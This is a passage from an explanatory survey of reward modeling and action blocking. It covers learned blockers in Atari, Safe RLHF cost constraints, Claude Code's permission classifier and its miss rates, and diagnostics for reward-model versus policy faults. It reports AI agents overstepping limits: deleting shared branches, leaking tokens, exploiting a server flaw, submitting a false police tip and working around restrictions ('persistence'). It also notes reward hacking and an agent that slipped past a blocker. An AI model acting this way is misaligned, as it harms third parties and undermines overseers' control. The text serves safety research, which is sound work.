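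The later methods avoided this with automatic labels. Bukharin and colleagues used human judgments only to evaluate the attacks, but their full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues relied mainly on the rule that an altered response should not score higher than the original. This is usually right for random damage, but some changes improve a response, such as deleting a repeated apology from an email.

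Automatic labels can correct only errors that a rule or another model can detect. They may also be wrong fairly often, since people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the largest reward model. People still have to find the errors that every available model shares, such as rewarding flattery or copied sentences.

The email company could afford human review. At the rates assumed earlier, checking 1,000 finds would cost $670, compared with $25,000 for physicians to check 1,000 medical replies. A medical developer could instead have physicians check a random 100 finds for $2,500, and pay for a full review only if the physicians disagreed with many of the automatic labels. In either case, the reviewers should look first at fluent finds that might be good ideas. If the owner likes the phone-number reply, it should go into the training data as the preferred response.

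## Blocking unacceptable actions during training and use

Suppose the owner has reviewed every error the search found, and the reward model now heavily penalizes the email that leaks everyone's salary. The assistant still receives this penalty only after it has written the email. If it also sends its own mail, the whole company will already have the salaries.

The agent can also forget the penalty, because a neural network that keeps training on new experience may lose what it learned from old experience. It may instead accept the penalty to get a larger reward later. If leaking the salaries loses the agent 100 points but settles a dispute that earns it 150, the agent gains 50 points overall. A larger penalty would fix this example, but some algorithms limit each reward to between −1 and +1, so enough small gains can outweigh any one penalty.

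The remedies proposed in 2018 therefore included side-constraints, learned rules that block an action instead of making it costly.

### Four hours of human blocking

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested blocking on three Atari games. An Atari agent can die millions of times without hurting anyone, so the team declared certain events in each game catastrophic. Training then went as follows:

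1. A new agent starts playing, slowly enough for a person to follow. The person sees each situation and the action the agent proposes.
2. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. Software records every situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about four hours, a classifier called the blocker trains on these records to imitate the person's decisions.
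5. The blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those that score above a threshold the team chose. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many harmless actions. The team suggests starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the final blocker |
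|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to hinder learning. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the team applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

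The team chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Someone can stop an email that leaks salaries just before it goes out. Losing a point in Pong often can't be prevented this late, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. An email that makes a small concession and leads to a lawsuit six months later would be similarly hard to block.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 used for training and retrained the blocker. This cut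 the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

A blocker can therefore fail in the same way as a frozen reward model. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of blocking as the agent's behavior changes.

### Why penalized agents relapsed

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker after the initial human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

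Random exploration might explain this, since these agents choose their moves partly by chance. To check, the team counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted the forbidden move after it had mastered the game. They varied whether the agent still chose moves partly by chance and whether it was still learning.

| How the agent chose its moves | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
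|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent kept learning, but switching off learning did, so the main cause was apparently forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it, and later updates can overwrite what it learned from them. The probability that the policy gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%, and the agent had to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn that it was bad.

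Penalties are still useful because they reduce the number of attempts a blocker has to catch. But the blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

### What a blocker costs to train

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

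Most of that time goes to watching harmless moves, so the blocker takes longer to train when the agent is safer and produces fewer examples of what to block. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days nonstop, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a blocker one very simple rule.

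For current language models, ρ can be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other internal work. Anthropic was looking for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and which were as serious as the four it already knew about. The search found only those four, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Even at 0.8 seconds per transcript, a person would need more than 360 years to collect 120 examples.

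Anthropic could search so many transcripts because it automated the search. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them.

### Finding dangerous examples sooner

The easiest improvement is to put the agent where catastrophes are likely. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed at the left edge after a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, so it rarely came near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that covering all three barriers would take 70 hours of labeling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the center or on the right.

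With off-policy feedback, people can also judge imagined situations that the agent has never reached. If one draft email in 100,000 were forbidden and each took 30 seconds to read, finding 120 forbidden drafts would take 100,000 hours and cost $2 million at $20 an hour. Employees could instead write 120 forbidden emails at five minutes each for $200, but these examples would cover only the leaks they thought of.

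In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to make both the agent and the blocker learn from less experience. Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. It had to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding squares with fire or water. A person blocked dangerous moves for at most 1,000 steps before a learned blocker took over. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training.

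| Agent | Grid with fire | Grid with water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 162 | 188 |
| The same, with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first, with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

Planning alone prevented more catastrophes than the blocker alone, and the combination worked best. But no combination reached zero, even in grids this small.

Prakash and colleagues also compared blockers trained on the planning agent's moves with blockers trained on the ordinary agent's moves. The planning data led to fewer false alarms but did not improve recall, the share of dangerous moves that the blocker catches. They report higher recall with planning data, but their figures for four sizes of training set average 98% with it and 98.5% without. On the water grid, a blocker trained on 1,000 labeled steps from the planning agent caught every dangerous move in its test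 set, yet the agent it guarded still went into the water 22 times. The test set evidently lacked some of the situations that the agent met in training.

### Constraints learned alongside the reward

For language models, Dai and colleagues introduced a different kind of constraint in 2024, called Safe RLHF. It has a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. People mark the more harmful response in each pair, and the cost model learns from these comparisons through the same Bradley–Terry formula. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, training then maximizes the average reward E[r] while keeping the average cost E[c] at or below a limit d. To do so, it optimizes

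E[r − λ(c − d)]

and adjusts λ along the way. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost falls below the limit, λ falls again.

Suppose a customer asks how to reach an employee who is on leave. Reply A gives out the employee's private number and has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. Reply B offers to pass on a message and has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The limit on average cost is 0. At λ = 0.1, A scores 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8 and B scores 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 2.1, so the policy learns to write A. The average cost then exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1/3, B scores higher than A.

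Because λ adjusts automatically, the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. However, the limit applies only to the average cost. An assistant that writes A a third of the time has an average cost of ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · (−1) = 0, which is within the limit. Without a KL penalty, this mixture is the best policy the constraint allows. Limiting the average may be acceptable for a mild fault such as bluntness, but it is useless for an email that the assistant must never send.

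*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that address some of these shortcomings. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. This seems closer to what is needed to prevent forbidden emails, since one terrible email in 10,000 changes the extreme end of the distribution even if it barely changes the average. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

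Another concern is that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computing, because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025).

Every method that uses a learned cost model depends on its accuracy. If the model rates a salary email as harmless, the constraint has no effect on that email, however strict the limit.

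### Permission checks in coding agents

Coding agents run commands on real computers, so they can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a learned check that can replace most of these questions. Anthropic's incident log included cases where one agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

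Routine actions such as reading a file go through automatically. For riskier ones, a language model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and applies written rules about what is dangerous and what the user has authorized. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reconsiders, this time writing out its reasoning. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

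| Version of the check | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The rules and the model's pretrained knowledge replace the 120 labeled catastrophes that the Pong blocker needed. But testing the check still requires real examples, which are as rare as the labor formula suggests. Anthropic had only 52 real overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

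Suppose these rates held for the email assistant, and it wrote 100,000 emails a year, 10 of them forbidden. The full check would let through 1.7 of the forbidden emails and hold up about 400 harmless ones. The quick answer alone, which is the stricter setting, would let through 0.7 and hold up 8,500. Reviewing the additional 8,100 emails at two minutes each would cost $5,400, so the stricter setting would save money if a forbidden email cost the company more than about $5,200.

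The miss rate was much higher when instructions were vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of the check, used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the 142 actions it should have stopped and blocked 20% of the 111 acceptable ones. Only 160 of these 253 actions reached the classifier. Among those, it missed 70% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

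Another Claude model first judged which actions were acceptable, and people checked further. The test was deliberately difficult, with more than half of the actions deserving to be blocked, so its rates don't predict how often ordinary users come to harm. They do show that the 17% figure depends on the kind of request. Telling an email assistant to "clear out the old customer threads" is this sort of instruction.

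### Are people better at blocking?

Human approval is a weak alternative because most people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

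The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not risking their own projects. The company's data from real use also support the automatic check, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

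Fatigue is also a problem for Saunders and colleagues' method. A blocker that perfectly imitated these testers would miss 86% of dangerous commands. The labor formula also assumes that the person is as alert on day 110, after millions of harmless moves, as on day one.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The owner of the email assistant would probably do better to approve a plan for a mass mailing than to approve 400 emails one by one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

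Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Unintended actions in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 happened in tests or internal work, where models often run without the safeguards that protect customers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data it was not supposed to, and got around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

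On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

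Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. Training that rewards finished tasks and gives nothing for stopping could plausibly produce this habit. Persistence also makes blocking harder, since the agent may try to work around the block too, which is a good reason to call in a person after repeated blocks. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

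A more serious case occurred in a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Dangerous behavior occurred in about one run in five, far more often than in the 481 million transcripts. Similar tests in a sealed simulation could supply examples for a blocker far more efficiently than waiting for them to occur.

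Anthropic has since added blocking to its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

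Removing access doesn't depend on a classifier recognizing a dangerous action, but someone has to do it correctly. In the four earlier incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The email company could keep the payroll files out of the assistant's reach and test that the assistant can't open them. The company would then need the blocker mainly for harmful emails that the assistant can write using information it needs for its work.

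## Finding out whether the reward model or the policy is at fault

Most bad emails are too mild for a blocker to stop. If the assistant keeps writing vague promises when the owner wants honest refusals, the reward model may be wrongly scoring the promises higher than the refusals, in which case the company needs better labels. Or the reward model may already score the refusals higher, and the problem is in how the company trains the policy.

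According to Leike and colleagues, one advantage of reward modeling is that developers can check the reward model and the policy separately. They defined the reward–result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior, so the recovered function describes what the agent seems to be optimizing.

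They gave these causes:

- **Rewards that are hard to learn from.** They may come too rarely, be badly shaped (give poor guidance along the way), or be of the wrong order of magnitude.
- **Stalled training.** Badly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, can stop progress early.
- **Too little exploration.** If the policy almost never writes a refusal, it can't find out that refusals score well. Even an agent that draws perfect conclusions from its evidence can fail this way.
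- **Unintended behavior during learning.** The agent may do harm before it has learned better.
- **Changed or hostile inputs.** The mail may change after training, or someone may write an email designed to confuse the assistant.

The order of magnitude matters because comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They found the value of 0.05 by trial and considered it important for stable training. A reward model can therefore rank every clip correctly and still train a bad policy because its rewards are too large or too small.

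### Many reward functions explain the same behavior

The 2018 definition assumes there is one reward function to recover. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest counterexample, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it explains honest refusals, vague promises and gibberish equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell had already described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

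Less trivial alternatives can matter in practice. Suppose the assistant always writes an honest refusal. One reward function that explains this ranks refusals first, vague promises second and insults last. Another swaps vague promises and insults. We can't tell the two apart until refusals become impossible, for example because a new company rule forbids them. The second function then ranks insults highest among the remaining options.

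Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. One source is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a promising state and takes it back on leaving. If Φ(s) is the bonus assigned to state s, and γ discounts later rewards, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

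R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent might earn 10 points for settling a dispute and nothing for asking the customer for details. A second set of rewards could add 4 points when the agent enters the state "details requested" and subtract 4 when it leaves. Asking then earns 4 and settling earns 10 − 4 = 6. Without discounting, the total is still 10, so the best policy is the same, and nobody could tell from that policy which rewards the agent had received.

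An observer who knows how an agent turns rewards into action probabilities can rule out some reward functions by measuring how often the agent makes each choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes agents whose probability of taking an action grows exponentially with the action's value. For these agents, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, an email that pleases half its readers and angers the rest averages 1 point whether those outcomes earn 2 and 0 points or 1 point each. The difference would matter only if the mix of readers changed. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

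But a policy whose training stalled may not follow any such rule. Inverse reinforcement learning treats every failure to learn as a preference, so if the assistant writes vague promises because it has hardly ever tried a refusal, the method will infer that it prefers vague promises. The 2018 definition therefore describes the problem well enough, but it doesn't give a unique measurement of it or identify its cause. A policy that competently pursues some other goal can look the same as one whose training stalled, and telling them apart takes different tests.

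### Splitting a shortfall into two parts

Measuring regret doesn't require inferring the agent's goals. A policy's regret under the reward model is the highest average score any policy could get from the reward model, minus this policy's average score. If the regret is zero, no other policy would score higher, so any remaining problem comes from the reward model.

Nobody knows the highest possible score for a language model, but any policy that scores higher than the trained one sets a minimum for the regret. If replies written by the company's staff average 7 points on the reward model and the assistant's average 5, the regret is at least 2. If training used a KL penalty, the comparison should include it, because training with the penalty sacrifices some score by design.

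To see how much of the owner's disappointment comes from each source, it helps to score three policies twice. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible by the true reward | 7 | 9 |
| The best possible by the reward model | 9 | 6 |
| The trained assistant | 5 | 4 |

The assistant falls 9 − 4 = 5 points short of the best true reward. Even perfect training on this reward model would have reached only 6, so the reward model accounts for 9 − 6 = 3 points of the shortfall. The other 6 − 4 = 2 points come from imperfect optimization. The assistant's regret under the reward model is 9 − 5 = 4.

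The optimization part can also be negative. Suppose another assistant scores 8 on the reward model and has a true reward of 7. Its 2-point shortfall consists of 3 points for the reward model and −1 for optimization, because completing its training would lower the true reward from 7 to 6. This is overoptimization, and only repairing the reward model would help.

A real company can't fill in the first two rows exactly, but it could approximate the first with carefully edited staff replies and the second with the highest-scoring policy from several training runs. The estimated split would then depend on how good these approximations are.

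### Comparing reward functions with EPIC

Developers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead in both directions. A correct reward looks bad if training fails, and a wrong reward looks good if it happens to produce the right behavior in the test environment. They proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), works as follows:

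1. Choose a broad collection of transitions, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows.
2. Remove the effect of potential shaping from each reward function. The formula replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the collection.
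4. Report the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones.

In the second step, a bonus for state s raises the reward for arriving there and lowers the reward for leaving, and the added terms cancel both changes. The correlation then ignores differences in scale. For a language model that receives one score per response, the second step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. If one reward model gives three drafts 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 12, 14 and 16, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If the other model instead gives them 1, 3 and 2, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5.

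Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance D guarantees a small regret. If one policy is optimal for reward function A and another for B, using the second policy costs at most

16 · K · ‖A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

in total reward as measured by A. Here ‖A‖ is the typical size of A's rewards, and K is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the collection. The guarantee is loose. With rewards of +1 or −1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, it comes to 16,000 · D. Total reward lies between −100 and 100 in this case, so the regret can never exceed 200, and the guarantee adds nothing unless D is below 0.0125. That takes a correlation above 0.9996. There is no guarantee in the other direction either, because very different reward functions do no harm in an environment where actions make no difference.

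Distances predicted training results much better than this formula suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions for a task in which an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal, then trained new policies on each one. In the table, true rewards closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | True reward | True reward with the wall moved |
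|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, from states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, from states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Built to deceive the test | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

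The rows for inverse reinforcement learning are another reason to doubt that the 2018 definition works as a measurement. The method trains a policy alongside the reward function, and those policies did well, at −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the recovered rewards did terribly. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the movements the original policies made and wrong elsewhere.

The last row shows why the collection of transitions has to be broad. Its reward function matches the true one except in a remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance looks tiny unless the collection also includes an expert's movements around the wall.

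EPIC measures only the reward model's part of a shortfall, because its guarantee applies to optimal policies. It also requires a true reward to compare the reward model with, which the email company lacks. A reward model trained on far more human comparisons could stand in for the true reward.

Developers can also test the reward model on artificial inputs. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this for a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The learned reward seemed to depend on whether any goal block was visible. When the team deleted the block from the picture, the reward model gave almost 1 point, although the agent had not reached the goal. Policies trained on this reward still did well, even in a grid with two goals, so their behavior did not reveal the fault in the reward model. The policies would fail in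 a grid where the agent could destroy the goals.

### Testing for four causes

Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four reasons why an agent trained on human labels might get a low game score. The table lists their tests and similar ones for the email assistant.

| Possible cause | Test in Atari | Test for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model doesn't fit the labels | Plot its rewards against the game score | Measure its agreement with new comparisons |
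| The policy doesn't maximize the learned reward | Look for poor play when the rewards do track the score | See whether staff replies score higher than the assistant's |
| Labelers make mistakes | Add a known share of wrong labels to simulated ones | Have several careful people relabel a sample |
| People want something other than the score | Compare reward models trained on human and simulated labels | Have the owner judge pairs on which careful labelers agree |

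With simulated labels, the learned rewards tracked the score reasonably well in most games, which largely ruled out a poor fit. Comparing human and simulated labels showed the combined effect of the annotator's mistakes and differences between the annotator's goals and the game's. The runs with errors added to the simulated labels helped separate the two. Both contributed in Montezuma's Revenge, where the annotator made mistakes and also penalized dying, which the game does not.

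Testing a reward model only on short clips can also make it look worse than it is. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a 25-step clip, but its total reward over 1,000 steps matched the score well.

In the game Private Eye, agents can hardly beat imitation of an expert even when they train on the true reward. A poor result there doesn't by itself show that the reward model is at fault, so a run on the true reward is a useful comparison.

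The email company could start with a test to tell whether the reward model or the policy is at fault. It takes 200 customer emails and pairs the assistant's reply to each with one from the staff. The owner picks the better reply without knowing who wrote it, and the reward model scores both. Suppose the owner prefers the staff's reply in 150 cases. If the reward model also scores the staff's reply higher in 120 of those, the policy is at fault, because it isn't writing the replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model does so in only 40, it is rewarding the policy for the wrong replies, and the company should then check the labels and whether the labelers share the owner's standards.

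Agreement with the owner doesn't prove that longer training would help. The model may be too small to write such replies, or the KL penalty may be keeping it too close to the model it started from. The company can test whether the penalty is the cause by training again with a weaker one.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

A reward model can rank drafts perfectly and still be a poor guide for training, because accuracy measures only which of two drafts scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt.

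Suppose the assistant usually chooses among a refusal, a vague promise and a firm date. One reward model scores them 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, and gives gibberish −5. Its ranking may be perfect, but the assistant almost never writes gibberish, and the scores of its usual responses differ by only hundredths of a point, so each update is tiny. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make those differences useful, but the occasional gibberish would then cause enormous updates.

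Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time rises tenfold. They also proved that, for a simplified kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with a very inaccurate one raises it quickly.

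They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different data and added a sixth that kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five learned models, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

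Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately flattened reward model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score most but was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much.

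Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one assistant's responses but give another's nearly equal scores, so the fault can lie in the combination of reward model and policy. Training the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's own responses seems to help. The reward model trained entirely on the starting policy's responses had twice the variance of the one trained only on responses from an existing dataset.

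Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The scores 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 then become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, exactly as 6, 3 and 0 would. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that this rescaling helps most in the middle of training, but *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it also amplifies noise. If the reward model's errors are around 0.05 points, a ranking based on differences of 0.01 is mostly chance, yet GRPO gives it as much weight as one based on differences of 3. When all the rewards for a prompt are equal, the prompt contributes no update, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes.

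Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar result a few months earlier in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. This evidence is weaker because other reward models judged the policies, and those were only 70 to 78% accurate, barely better than the best ones used in training. Variance explains only part of the result, since the reward models that worked best gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality.

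Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the drafts, so low reward variance doesn't slow it down. If it selects clearly better drafts than the trained policy writes, the reward model is probably accurate enough, and the company should look for the problem in the training.

### Recovering a reward from a language model

Language models trained with a KL penalty allow a more precise version of inverse reinforcement learning, because the best policy has a known form. If π₀ is the starting policy and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy π for a reward r satisfies, for each prompt,

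r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant

A developer can therefore calculate the reward from how much more or less likely each response has become. Suppose training with β = 0.1 has made a refusal three times as likely and a vague promise half as likely. The recovered reward is then 0.1 · log(3/0.5), or about 0.18 points, higher for the refusal than for the promise. If the reward model scores the refusal one point higher, the policy has moved much less than that difference justifies. The best policy would have multiplied the odds of a refusal over a vague promise by e¹⁰, about 22,000, instead of 6. Comparing the recovered reward with the reward model's scores comes close to measuring the gap that Leike and colleagues defined.

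In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover a reward using only responses from the trained model and the starting model. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, then train a network to score the trained model's response higher than the others. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with five known reward models. The recovered scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones and ranked 84 to 88% of pairs the same way.

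They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to the original trained models' answers in 46 to 49% of cases. On average, the new policies achieved about 94% of the original gain in the known reward. However, their KL divergence from the original trained model was still about half that of the untrained starting model, so the recovered reward evidently reproduced most of the benefit but not the policy itself.

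The method can show what changed during training. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered reward into interpretable features, and those most active in known cases of reward hacking included padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. But they needed labeled examples of hacking, perhaps 100 to 500, to find these features, so the method could miss a new kind of hacking.

Recovering a reward from a model's behavior can't show that the model pursues that reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behavior. A correlation of 0.85 is also hard to interpret as a measure of the gap, because the shortfall from 1 may come from an error in the recovery or from the policy having learned something other than its reward model. Responses that neither model writes provide no evidence.

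*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a model only to imitate good answers is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The model's probabilities therefore contain a reward for each token, but only up to potential shaping, the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues described.

### Adapting the reward model to a weak policy

If the policy is at fault, developers can still try to fix the problem by changing the reward model. Leike and colleagues suggested that the reward model might need to be tailored to the agent's shortcomings, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe states, rather than only capturing what people want.

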